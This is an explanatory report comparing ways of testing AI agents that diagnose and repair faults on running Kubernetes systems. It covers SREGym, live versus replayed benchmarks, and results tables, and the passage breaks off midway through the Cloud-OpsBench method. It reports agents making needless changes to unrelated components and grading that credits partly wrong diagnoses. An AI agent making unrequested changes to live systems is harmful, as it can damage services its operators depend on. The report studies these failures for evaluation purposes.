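# Evaluating AI agents that operate real infrastructure through tools and screens

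## How testing an agent on a live system differs from asking it questions

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies now connect agents to the computer systems behind their websites, payments and databases. The agents search monitoring data, edit dashboards, restart failed programs and sometimes work through a graphical screen as an employee would. Human engineers do this work as part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping services available, which includes finding and repairing failures. At Honeycomb, a monitoring company, agents make nearly 20% of all interactive queries each month, according to its director of AI strategy, quoted in a July 2026 announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Evaluating these agents means finding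 out how well they do such work and what they damage in the process.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test failures on running systems, describes a case in Astronomy Shop, a demonstration web shop made up of many small programs, or services. The services send one another requests over a network, and a load generator simulates customer traffic (OpenTelemetry, *Demo Architecture*). The front end produces the pages that customers see, and a separate cart service stores the items in their carts (OpenTelemetry, *Cart Service*). To reach the cart service, the front end reads its address from a setting called CART_ADDR.

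The test removes the setting that holds the address for cart requests, so the front end can't send them, though every program keeps running. At the same time, memory is tight in a part of the shop unrelated to carts.

Clark and colleagues print the steps of two agents side by side on a task where the shop's front end was missing its cart setting, CART_ADDR. Stratus, an agent that researchers designed for SRE, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It listed the shop's programs and found all of them running. It then found that the product catalogue had a memory limit of only 20 mebibytes, which was true but unrelated to the carts. It changed the catalogue's configuration and failed the task, with the cart setting still missing. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.4 and began with the records of cart requests, which showed that requests were failing although the programs looked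 healthy. It inspected the front end's settings, saw that CART_ADDR was absent and put it back, and the services recovered. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrongly blamed the software that records requests and never inspected the front end in any of its runs.

### The loop and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into actions. It sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and the results so far. The model replies with a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, a query or another function. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and calls the model again, repeating this cycle until the model stops or time runs out. The finished record of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. The steps of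 Stratus and Codex above are two short trajectories.

The harness also controls how much of each result reaches the model. Stratus's harness filters monitoring data and passes on only what seems relevant. Clark and colleagues report that the two coding agents instead pull the raw data into the model's input. Any test of "Claude Sonnet 4.6" on the cart failure is therefore a test of the model in a particular harness.

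Tool calls need a format that both sides can read. Without a common format, every new data source requires its own connecting code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* addressed this problem in 2024. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between servers, which offer data and tools, and clients on the agent's side, which call them. In Model Context Protocol's sample request for its July 2026 version, the client asks to call a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". A client can also request a list of the server's tools.

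That version of MCP keeps no session between calls, so each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it. If a server has to carry something over from one call to the next, it returns an explicit label, which the model includes in a later call. The system behind the server still keeps state. A request to delete a database removes the company's records, even though the protocol retains nothing about the request.

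### What the agent reads and what it changes

Agents, like engineers, seldom observe a failure directly. They work from telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory in use or errors per second. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. A trace follows one request from service to service and records how long each step took and whether it failed. Traces were the useful telemetry in the cart case because the fault lay in the connection between two services that each worked on their own.

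Each kind of telemetry has its own storage software and often its own query language. Prometheus is a common store for metrics, Loki is a common store for logs, and Jaeger stores traces. Prometheus uses a language called PromQL. The PromQL query `sum(rate(http_requests_total{service="frontend",code="500"}[5m]))` returns the number of front-end requests per second that ended in a server error, averaged over the last five minutes. If `5m` is changed to `1h`, the query still runs, but a failure that began ten minutes ago looks much smaller because it is averaged over the whole hour. Engineers save the queries they need most as panels on a dashboard, a page of live graphs, so an agent that edits a dashboard is mostly writing queries and choosing how to display the results.

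Telemetry is also incomplete. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated service operations, lists the usual reasons: systems keep traces for only a sample of requests, metrics average away detail, some logs never arrive, and the clocks on different machines are out of sync.

Astronomy Shop runs on Kubernetes, software that runs services across a group of machines called a cluster. Each program is packaged in a container with everything it needs. Kubernetes puts containers into pods, often one per pod, and assigns each pod to a machine, called a node. Engineers rarely start a pod by hand. Instead, they write a deployment, which specifies the program to run, the number of copies, the memory and the settings. Controllers inside Kubernetes repeatedly compare the deployment with what is actually running and correct any difference,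 so a pod that crashes normally comes back without help. Some settings, such as CART_ADDR, are environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Others are stored in a ConfigMap, a shared list of settings. A namespace separates one group of services from another on the same cluster. An operator is an extra controller that manages one complicated application, such as a database.

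Engineers and agents work on the cluster through a command-line program, `kubectl`. Some of its commands only read information, such as `kubectl get`, which lists objects and their status, and `kubectl logs`, which prints what a container has written. Others, including `set`, `patch`, `delete` and `rollout`, change things. Kubernetes could not repair the cart failure by itself because the error was in the description. The controllers kept a front end running without the address, as the deployment now specified. A pod's status of "Running" means little more than that its program has started, so Stratus's opening scan could not have revealed the fault.

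An agent can reach all this in three ways. With structured tools, designers write a function for each type of request, and the model fills in the arguments. Stratus has such tools for metrics, traces and maps of which service depends on which. A harness can check these calls and reject any that aren't on the list, but the agent can do only what the designers foresaw. A command shell accepts any typed command. Claude Code and Codex used one to find the addresses of the monitoring servers and write their own web requests to them. Structured tools and shells can overlap. For example, SREGym offers `kubectl` through an MCP server, so the agent sends what looks like a shell command as a tool call.

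A computer-use agent receives images of a graphical screen and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) cites OSWorld, an interactive computer environment with hundreds of tasks, as an example of a test of this skill. Using a screen lets an agent operate software that has no other interface, but it makes some easy tasks hard. For example, a metrics tool would return error counts as exact numbers, but on a screen the agent sees them as a thin line in an image, and it has to find the menu that sets the time range before it can interpret the line.

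### From a fixed question to a live task

Most tests of language models have been static. The model receives a fixed input and gives one response, which a grader compares with a reference answer. MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic and professional subjects, works like this. HumanEval is similar, but it asks for short programs and checks them with a set of tests instead of a reference answer. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, credits both with being standardized, repeatable and easy to compare across models, but notes that a model can do well on them and still fail as an agent, for instance by leaving out a necessary tool call. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, defend static testing where it fits and warn against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. A static question can test whether a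 model can say what a ConfigMap is for, without the need for a cluster.

One could turn the cart failure into a static question: "Customers of a web shop cannot use their carts. All pods are running. The front end's deployment has no value for CART_ADDR. What is the cause?" Any competent model would answer correctly, because whoever wrote the question has already done the hard part, which was deciding to look at the front end. Adding a hundred other settings and a few thousand log lines would make the question harder, but someone would still have chosen which lines to include.

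A live task leaves that work to the agent. Clark and colleagues define it as a set of four things, P = (E, I, F, O), and the cart case has all of them:

- E is the environment, a system that is really running. Here it is Astronomy Shop with its databases, its simulated customers and the Kubernetes cluster underneath.
- I is the interface, the tools through which the agent observes the environment and acts on it.
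- F is the set of injected faults. Fault injection means breaking a system on purpose, in a known way; here the tester removes CART_ADDR. The set can also include noise, minor disturbances such as the memory pressure, which the agent has to tell apart from the cause.
- O stands for "oracles", the checks that decide whether the agent succeeded. Much of the field calls a program that does this a verifier.

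SREGym requires two submissions from the agent. The first is a diagnosis, a written statement of what caused the failure, which another language model compares with the known cause. The second is a mitigation, a change that should end the failure. When the agent declares it finished, a verifier examines the state of the system. The diagnosis is still close to a static question because it has a reference answer, while the mitigation can only be judged by whether the system works.

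Zhao and colleagues use "fault" narrowly, to mean a condition that can produce wrong behaviour. They distinguish it from the failure, in which the service departs from what it should deliver, and from the symptoms that someone can observe. The missing setting is the fault, the unusable carts are the failure, and the broken requests in the traces are symptoms. The researchers define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. This definition is practical but slightly arbitrary, because it depends on how far back anyone investigates. Injecting a fault avoids this problem because the tester already knows what caused the failure.

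### What changes when the system is running

An agent working on a live system chooses its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues write each decision as dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, Oₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P), where π is the agent's way of choosing, Bₜ its current list of possible causes, Oₜ everything it has observed up to time t, Gₜ the map of which services depend on which, Kₜ its background knowledge, T its tools and P its permissions. The decision dₜ can be a query, a test, a change to the system, a call for human help or a decision to stop. A few minutes into the same incident, two agents can differ in everything on the right-hand side except their tools and permissions, because Oₜ depends on what each has asked for. Stratus and Codex were no longer answering the same question once one had opened the product catalogue and the other the cart traces. A grader who reads only the final diagnosis cannot tell whether an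 error came from poor reasoning or from gathering the wrong evidence.

An agent's actions also change the evidence it sees later. When an agent changes a deployment's memory limit, Kubernetes replaces the old pods with new ones, whose logs start empty. Zhao and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the retries add traffic that makes the delays worse. Restarting a pod empties its memory and shortens the delays for a while, so an agent that restarts the pod and then checks the graphs sees the service recovering, even though the faulty release is still running.

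Xuan and colleagues consider an evaluation interactive only when what the system encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and this dependence matters for the judgment. A task with a single tool call can therefore qualify, while a twenty-turn conversation whose prompts were all fixed in advance does not. By the same reasoning, letting a model use a calculator to answer an exam question does not make the evaluation interactive.

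A live system also keeps changing while the agent does nothing, as simulated customers buy things, controllers move pods, and noise comes and goes. Telemetry may lag behind the failure it describes. A slow agent and a fast one therefore see somewhat different systems, and an agent that checks its repair after ten seconds may see errors that are already clearing or miss ones that have yet to return. In the payment example, rolling back the release removes the cause, but Zhao and colleagues count the recovery as complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have drained. Delay also does harm that it wouldn't on an exam question, because the shop can't make sales while its carts are broken.

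The tester must also restore the system after each attempt. Answering a question doesn't change it, but Stratus's attempt left the shop with a changed product catalogue and still no cart setting. Before the next attempt, the tester has to rebuild the shop, start the traffic, inject the fault again and wait for the symptoms to appear. Anything left over from the previous run, such as a pod that is still starting or an old error in the logs, gives the next agent evidence that the earlier one didn't have. Testers usually run each task several times to estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) or that all k do (pass^k), and both estimates assume that every attempt starts from the same state.

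A task may have several correct end states, and an agent can reach each in many ways. Codex restored the setting with one `kubectl` command, but it could also have patched the deployment, or rolled it back to an earlier version if Kubernetes still had one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes one way to handle this variety, called final-state evaluation, in tests where agents serve a simulated customer. The tester runs a correct sequence of tool calls, saves the resulting state, and accepts any trajectory that ends in an equivalent state. This suits a booking database, where a seat is either reserved or not. In a cluster, "equivalent" is harder to define. Two good repairs of the front end can leave different version histories, pods and spellings of the same address, so checking whether cart requests succeed works better than checking whether every object matches a saved copy. Even a sound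 final check doesn't measure how the agent reached the end state, so an agent that restores the carts with one command and an agent that restarts half the shop in the process would both pass.

Finally, an agent's mistakes on a live system can do damage, whereas a wrong answer to an exam question only loses a mark. A wrong change can turn a partial failure into a complete one or permanently delete data. Stratus's needless edit to the product catalogue was mild by comparison. Tool designers can have a person approve risky actions. Under the 2026 version of MCP, a tool can pause mid-call and ask the user to confirm, and the database company Supabase plans to use this before running queries that would delete data. Test designers then have to specify who answers such a request and whether an agent that stops to ask should score higher or lower than one that goes ahead.

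No single test handles all of this, because the more a system responds to the agent, the harder it is to hold constant between attempts. Researchers and companies have chosen different compromises, and they disagree mainly about where to test agents. Clark and colleagues want to test them on running systems with injected faults, because the skills in question are forming a hypothesis, probing the system and watching how it responds. Others would record a failure once and answer every agent's queries from that recording, so that all agents have the same evidence available and anyone can repeat the test. Still others would judge agents by their work in production, arguing that only real incidents, with real engineers and real consequences, can show whether an agent is useful.

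## The case for testing agents on running systems

An engineer on call looks at a few graphs, suspects a cause, tries something to check it, changes a setting and watches whether the errors stop. Clark and colleagues argue that a test has to let agents do all of this, and that stored telemetry does not allow it. They write that "partial signals, noise, and evolving state are intrinsic to production", and that without these, troubleshooting is reduced to sorting through logs.

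The argument is strongest for repairs, since only a running shop can show whether the carts work again. It is weaker for diagnosis, because much of diagnosis is reading, and an agent can also read a recording. The claim for diagnosis is that agents will try actions whose results nobody recorded. For example, an agent might start a temporary container beside a silent service and use it to send the service a request. A dataset would contain the reply only if someone had sent the same request during the original failure.

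### AIOpsLab and ITBench

Researchers long tested automated diagnosis on fixed datasets, in which a program had to spot an anomaly or name the cause of a failure that was already over. In 2025 two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, put agents on live clusters instead. Both install working applications on Kubernetes, break them on purpose and give an agent the tools to investigate and repair them.

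AIOpsLab divides each failure into four tasks and scores them separately: noticing that something is wrong, locating the faulty component, explaining the root cause and fixing the problem. ITBench sets up its failures with Ansible, a tool that runs scripted installation steps on groups of machines. It also covers compliance and cloud spending. Early agents did badly. Those built on the best models of the time succeeded in 11.4% of ITBench's SRE scenarios, according to the version of its paper published at the ICML conference in 2025. The 13.8% figure sometimes cited comes from an earlier preprint.

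SREGym's team includes people who worked on these two benchmarks, and Clark and colleagues bluntly criticize both. AIOpsLab scores four tasks separately, which breaks up a process in which early evidence shapes later decisions. It also passes every action through an orchestrator built for one style of agent, so anyone with a different design has to rewrite their agent to take part. Both benchmarks mostly inject a single application-level fault into a cluster where nothing else is going wrong.

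Clark and colleagues object most strongly to staging failures with chaos engineering tools. Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately disrupting a system to see whether it copes, and its tools drop packets, kill pods or slow down processors. A failure staged this way leaves nothing in the cluster to repair. If packets go missing because the tool is dropping them, the only remedy is to switch the tool off. By their count, 6 of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios depend on a chaos tool in this way. They want testers to inject defects that an agent can find and correct, such as a wrong port number.

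### How SREGym stages a failure

SREGym has 90 problems, each defined by a short Python program. One uses Social Network, a demonstration application made of many services. SREGym installs the application, starts simulated user traffic and changes the network port of the service that handles users, so other services can no longer reach it. The program also stores a one-sentence description of this root cause and the checks used later to determine whether the agent succeeded.

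The agent then receives access to the cluster through five MCP servers. Three provide metrics, logs and traces, one runs `kubectl` commands, and one accepts the agent's submissions. The first four are optional. SREGym requires only two submissions, one for the diagnosis and one for the finished repair, so the same problem can test both a specialised system such as Stratus and a general coding agent such as Codex.

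SREGym includes faults at lower levels of the system than earlier benchmarks do. Some are wrong settings in an application or in Kubernetes, and others are bugs in an application's code or errors by the controller that manages a database. At a lower level, SREGym uses eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the operating system, to make an application's requests to the operating system fail. It can also corrupt a sector of a disk, so that a database crashes when it reads its files. An agent that sees the crash has to work out that the database didn't cause it.

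Noise makes this harder. Clark and colleagues define it as a brief disturbance that clears up by itself, such as a restarted pod, a slow network connection or a burst of load on one machine. In their noisy runs, SREGym started two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. An irrelevant disturbance was therefore active 40% to 80% of the time, depending on how much the two overlapped.

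Some problems combine several faults. In one, Social Network has the wrong port described above and a scheduling error that keeps a monitoring pod from starting. Users notice only the effects of the wrong port, so the agent has to work out which fault matters more. In other problems, several components fail together because of a shared dependency, and the agent has to trace the symptoms back to it.

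Metastable failures make the best case for testing on a live system. In these failures, a short disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself after the disturbance ends. SREGym's example uses a hotel reservation application whose services call one another. The tester configures a caller to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. The tester then sends the application a heavy load of 3,000 requests per second and briefly uses up processor time on the machines.

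Responses now take longer than 50 milliseconds, so callers time out and resend their requests. One request can become 31 attempts, which take about a second and a half if each retry immediately follows a timeout (31 × 50 ms = 1.55 s). In the worst case, the application receives 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts per second. When the processor stress ends, the application regains its full capacity, but the retries keep it overloaded, so responses stay slow and the retry storm continues.

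Nothing crashes during such a storm, and the event that started it is over by the time an agent looks for it. The metastable problems also include a cap on processor time or memory, which leaves the application little room to recover. The cap produces no errors or failed traces, so an agent can find it only by reading the deployment's configuration. According to Clark and colleagues, a proper repair removes the cap and restarts the application so that it begins without a backlog, though agents sometimes restored service just by correcting the application's setting and restarting it.

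A recording of the storm would contain the timeouts and the retry setting, and a careful reader might infer the rest, but it couldn't show what happens when an agent lowers the retry count and leaves the backlog in place. SREGym can, because its mitigation check examines the system after the repair. Each problem has its own check, which combines what users experience, such as the share of requests that succeed, with the state of the programs and the cluster. For metastable failures, the check continues for a while because a system that looks healthy for a minute may relapse.

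### What agents scored

Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model on all 90 problems, three times each without noise and three times with it, for a total of 270 runs per combination in each condition. Each run had a 30-minute limit. Each cell in the table shows the success rate without noise, followed by the rate with noise. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

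| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |

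Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every combination, by about ten points in three of the four. It barely affected mitigation, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which lost 17 points and often ran out of time. Clark and colleagues read the trajectories and found that all the agents tended to assume the first plausible anomaly was the cause, and in a noisy cluster that anomaly was sometimes the noise. In several runs an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance it was already investigating.

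Mitigation held up better because agents could notice that a repair hadn't worked and try again, which they can do only on a live system. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and even in 62% of runs with a wrong one. The corresponding figures are 84% and 54% for Claude Code, 76% and 35% for Codex, and 68% and 22% for Stratus with Kimi K2.5.

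Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made 212 successful repairs in 270 runs, and 64 of them followed a wrong diagnosis. In some of these, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. In others, it saw the failure persist, dropped its first idea and formed a better one. Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. With noise, the two averages were nearly equal (1.6 and 1.5), and Stratus's success rate after a wrong diagnosis fell to 44%.

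These figures show that a score for diagnosis is a poor substitute for a score for repair, and vice versa, although the skills are related. A test that ends with the diagnosis would have failed those 64 runs, even though the application was working again at the end. It would also have passed the runs in which an agent named the cause but couldn't fix it, which made up nearly a third of the correct diagnoses for Stratus with Kimi K2.5.

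### The thirteen new failure types

SREGym takes 34 of its 90 problems directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 use similar faults in different applications and components. The remaining 13 involve faults or combinations of faults that neither earlier benchmark had, including the disk errors and the metastable failures. The next table compares the old problems with the 13 new ones, counting only runs in which the agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right. Again, the first figure is without noise and the second is with it.

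| Agent and model | 34 problems from earlier benchmarks | 13 new failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% → 45.1% | 17.9% → 10.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% → 27.5% | 10.3% → 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% → 52.0% | 28.2% → 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% → 51.0% | 15.4% → 17.9% |

The drop in performance is steep without noise, and unfamiliar applications don't explain it. Claude Code scored 70.5% on the 43 similar problems, higher than on the old ones. Clark and colleagues conclude that agents handle ordinary application faults well but struggle when a failure starts below the application or has several interacting causes.

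The noisy runs complicate that conclusion. Three of the four combinations scored higher on the new failures with noise than without it, though noise should have lowered their scores. Codex and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 each gained only one success in 39 runs, but Claude Code went from 11 successes to 19. With noise, Claude Code, which scored best overall, did almost as well on the new failures as on the old ones, so its steep fall disappears.

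Noise probably didn't help Claude Code. Thirteen problems with three attempts each are too few to measure an agent's ability precisely, and three problems that went from always failing to always passing would more than account for the change. A difference of eight successes would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if the 39 runs were independent, and they aren't, because attempts at the same problem tend to turn out alike. The evidence that new failure types are harder is stronger for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and for Codex, whose scores stayed low in both conditions.

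The trajectories for the disk problem are more informative than the percentages. In this problem, the storage under a database returns intermittent errors, the database crashes, and a cache that depends on it starts to report failures. Clark and colleagues looked at nine noise-free runs, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex. The agents never identified the disk as the cause. They blamed dropped connections from the cache, too much user traffic, or an application that mishandled read errors. None ran the standard commands that print a machine's hardware errors or a disk's health report.

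In another case, the tester made an application that was already short of capacity run garbage collection far too often. Garbage collection frees memory that a program no longer needs. One agent saw in the traces that requests spent about 300 milliseconds between the front end and a profile service, although the service finished its own work in microseconds. The agent inferred that a rule was delaying network traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. It spent the rest of the run trying to remove this rule, which did not exist, and never looked at the garbage collection setting.

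This agent could have discovered its mistake by listing the network rules on the running system, but a live environment only makes such a check possible and doesn't ensure that the agent does it. In a third problem, the tester gave a database an invalid password, and agents often blamed the memory limits of the program trying to connect. They had already seen that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the login failed, which points to the password. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed memory. A recording would have exposed this mistake just as well, because the agent had the evidence and misread it.

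### Results from newer models

The fourth version of the SREGym paper, dated 17 November 2026, still reports results for models from early 2026, and newer models do much better. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu et al., 2026) compares results on SREGym-Lite, a smaller selection of 17 faults. As of 15 October, the best result for Claude Sonnet 5 was 45.1%, in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 76.5% in Codex, as did Claude Opus 5 in an agent called CloudThinker. Devin Oncall, Cognition's incident agent, diagnosed and repaired every fault with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. CloudThinker also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

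Cognition ran the Devin tests itself, while the other scores come from SREGym's public leaderboard. Even so, with two agents at 100%, the smaller set can no longer distinguish the best agents. But Rachleff and colleagues call the test systems "contained" and say that in real companies, which have old software and far more telemetry, agents still stop at the first plausible cause.

Their caution applies to SREGym as a whole. Its systems are live, but they are demonstration applications with simulated users, running on a cluster with three worker machines. An agent can search the entire cluster in a few minutes. Clark and colleagues found that agents made only about 19 to 28 read-only `kubectl` calls before their first change.

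Supporters of live testing can answer that a programmable system lets them keep making new problems. SREGym has 47 basic faults that testers can apply to 139 services, which gives 3,623 workable pairs of fault and target before anyone adds noise or combines faults. Its 90 problems use 2.5% of those pairs. The total slightly overstates the variety available, because 3,475 of the pairs use general Kubernetes faults that fit any of the 139 services, and only nine involve a machine's hardware or operating system. New problems will be easiest to make where agents are already strong. Hard ones, like the retry storm, still need a person to work out the timing.

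Companies have nevertheless begun to use SREGym as an outside check. In *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*, Sugue (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog tested its investigation model, Scout, on SREGym. Datadog described Scout's high-effort setting as competitive with leading models at no more than half the cost. The company had trained Scout in simulated investigations with known causes and also built an internal test from real alerts and archived telemetry, so it didn't rely on live testing alone.

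### A diagnosis pipeline without an agent

The most awkward evidence for proponents of live testing comes from SREGym's own team. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that diagnoses SREGym faults without a language model agent. An ordinary program investigates the fault and consults Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of supplied answers and so writes no commands or reports.

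The program first reads the cluster's objects, recent events, logs and resource use, groups them by component and summarises whatever looks wrong. Jev picks the component that most likely started the trouble. The program then gathers more detail about that component and numbers the pieces of evidence. Jev decides whether the component is the origin of the failure, a victim of another component or unrelated, and selects the evidence that best supports its choice. If the component is a victim, the program moves on to the components it depends on. If the evidence doesn't hold up, the program examines another candidate. Finally, the program fills in a diagnosis report.

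In one of the faults, pods of a web server in Social Network kept running out of memory. Their deployment specified a limit of 256 mebibytes, but each new pod had a limit of only 16. The cause was a mutating webhook, a small service that Kubernetes calls when it creates an object and that can modify the object. The cluster had four other webhook configurations, so finding one was not enough to identify the cause.

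The program compared the pods with their deployment, found the mismatch, and reported it in the summary along with the webhook that applied to these pods. Jev then chose the web server from a list of components and "admission webhook" from a list of possible culprits. It next picked the memory mismatch out of 26 pieces of evidence. All five attempts at this fault passed.

The pipeline attempted 21 faults five times each, and 80 of its 105 diagnoses (76%) passed. The median attempt took 14.6 seconds, and all the calls to Jev cost an estimated 15 cents. The fastest combination in Clark and colleagues' main experiment, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, took an average of 114 seconds to submit a diagnosis. The success rates aren't comparable, because the pipeline worked on a smaller set of faults and GPT-6 Astra graded its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded those in the main experiment.

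None of the steps that Su and colleagues describe changes the cluster. The pipeline inspects the cluster, chooses a component and inspects again, and a sufficiently complete copy of the cluster's state could have supplied everything it read. So most of these 21 faults could be diagnosed correctly without experimenting on a running system. This weakens the claim that a snapshot removes the skills worth measuring, at least for diagnosis.

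The agents' behaviour also supports testing them on running systems. In Clark and colleagues' runs, between 60% and 72% of all tool calls were `kubectl` commands that only read information. Claude Code and Codex used between 7% and 9% of their calls to actively test whether one part of the system could reach another. About a fifth of the commands Codex used to change the cluster started temporary containers, which it used to test the network from inside. Stratus hardly ever did either of these things, and with the same model it diagnosed fewer failures than Claude Code. However, the two agents differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the network tests.

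The pipeline's results also show a limit of following a fixed procedure. It passed all five attempts on 16 faults and failed every attempt on the other five. An agent that chooses its own steps may fail once and succeed the next time because it looked somewhere else. The pipeline checks the same places every time, so if its program doesn't collect the evidence that identifies the fault, or presents it badly, another attempt won't help.

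The collector also relies on a good deal of human diagnosis, since somebody decided in advance that it should compare each pod with its deployment and match webhooks to pods. Su and colleagues acknowledge that it did substantial diagnostic work. They maintain SREGym, so they knew what sorts of faults it injects, while engineers facing a new outage don't have that knowledge. The collector thus gives Jev some of the help that a static question gives a model.

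The pipeline also makes no repairs, so it would have reported the webhook to the engineers but left the pods crashing. The result therefore narrows the case for live testing but doesn't overturn it. A live system seems unnecessary for diagnosing familiar faults whose traces a program can collect in advance. It is still necessary for repairs, and it may be necessary for diagnosing failures like the retry storm, where the system's response to a change is part of the evidence.

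### Real tools outside operations

Researchers who study general tool use have made a similar argument. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, connects agents to 36 production MCP servers with 220 tools and gives them 1,000 tasks. The tasks don't name the tools, so an agent has to work out which ones it needs, and it usually has to combine several.

Its designers chose real servers over mocked tools, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers. Mocks need few resources and behave the same way every time, but they can respond sensibly only to requests their authors foresaw. Suppose an agent searches a customer database with a date in the wrong format. A real server might return an error, an empty list or every record it has, and the agent must recognise what happened and correct the request. A mock whose author never considered the wrong format may return the prepared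 answer anyway, so the agent passes without having used the tool properly. A mock can also fail an agent that takes a sensible route its author didn't think of, because it has no answer prepared for that route.

This is the same argument about unforeseen probes, applied to a setting where nothing is broken. It is narrower than the argument for SREGym because MCP-Atlas grades the facts in an agent's final answer and doesn't ask the agent to repair anything. Unlike mocks, real servers change as their owners update the software and the data behind it, so two agents tested a month apart may get different replies to the same request.

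## The case for recording a failure once and replaying it

Two agents tested an hour apart on a cluster with an injected fault can get different replies, even if nobody updates anything. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cloud-OpsBench* that this undermines live comparisons between agents. A tester can keep the fault's type, target and settings the same, but how bad the failure gets, how long it lasts and how far it spreads also depend on the cluster's state at that moment, such as its traffic, where Kubernetes has placed the pods and which requests are already being retried.

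Suppose the tester slows the network between two services. In one run, requests still finish just inside their time limit, and the shop is only slow. In the next, a pod lands on a busier machine, requests exceed the limit, callers retry them, and errors appear in four services. If the agent in the first run finds the fault and a different agent in the second doesn't, the second agent may have had the harder problem. Repeating the runs gives a fairer average, but the two agents still never get the same observations, so a researcher can't directly compare their investigations to see where one went wrong.

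Wang and colleagues also object to the time it takes to rebuild the system for every live run. Their main experiment tested 11 models on 754 failures each, for a total of 8,294 investigations. If setup and cleanup took ten minutes each time, they alone would occupy a single cluster for 58 days. The researchers propose staging each failure once, recording what the diagnostic tools return, and answering every agent from that recording. They accept that live variation is useful for testing how robust an agent is, but they object to using it to rank agents.

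### Searching files of recorded telemetry

An earlier test, *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave agents more than 68 GB of stored metrics, logs and traces from 335 failures in a telecom database, a bank and an online market. The failures came from a yearly contest in automated operations. Some of the contest's labels were wrong or had no data behind them, so three engineers checked 412 records and kept those where the telemetry supported the labelled cause.

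Each question names a half-hour window and asks for the component where the failure began, the time it began, the reason, or some combination. An answer counts as correct only if every requested part is right. No model can read half a billion lines of telemetry at once, so the researchers built an agent in which one model decides what to examine and another writes Python code to extract it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, the agent solved 11.34% of the questions, but none of those that asked for all three parts. The result dates from January 2025, so it doesn't show how well current models would do.

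One case that Xu and colleagues print shows a weakness in the scoring. An agent received full marks for a partly wrong diagnosis because the question asked only which component of the bank's system had failed. The agent looked for unusual metrics, discarded isolated spikes, followed the traces to a server called Tomcat01 and read its logs. It correctly named Tomcat01 but blamed lost network packets, when the recorded reason was network latency.

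*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), a later study of the same data, found that this agent often left files unopened and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. Clark and colleagues saw the same behavior on live clusters, so a recording is enough to expose it. The later study also computed the evidence in advance and gave every method an identical copy. This isolates reasoning very well, but the agent no longer chooses what to look at, which is much of the job.

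Wang and colleagues want the agent to still choose what to look at. They don't count OpenRCA as interactive, because its agent searches a set of files instead of querying a system. In one of their own cases, customers of a train-booking site report failed payments. The agent has to ask which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the reply and request its logs, which show that a database is rejecting all writes. The difference is smaller than they suggest, since an agent that writes Python also decides which file to open next. But their test does use the kinds of query that engineers use, and each reply covers only what the agent asked about.

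### How Cloud-OpsBench makes a recording

Wang and colleagues stage their failures on a real Kubernetes cluster of four machines. It runs either OnlineBoutique, a demonstration shop with 11 services, or TrainTicket, the booking site, which has 41. They drew 57 types of fault from Kubernetes documentation, developer forums and research papers. Language model agents then do most of the work on each case:

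1. One agent writes a plan that names the target, the commands that will cause the fault and the signs that should follow.
2. Another restores the cluster to a clean state, confirms that the application works and carries out the plan.
3. A third checks that the fault is present, that the target has failed in the expected way and that any expected wider symptoms have appeared.
4. If the check fails, the first agent may correct the plan, up to three times. After that, the researchers drop the case.
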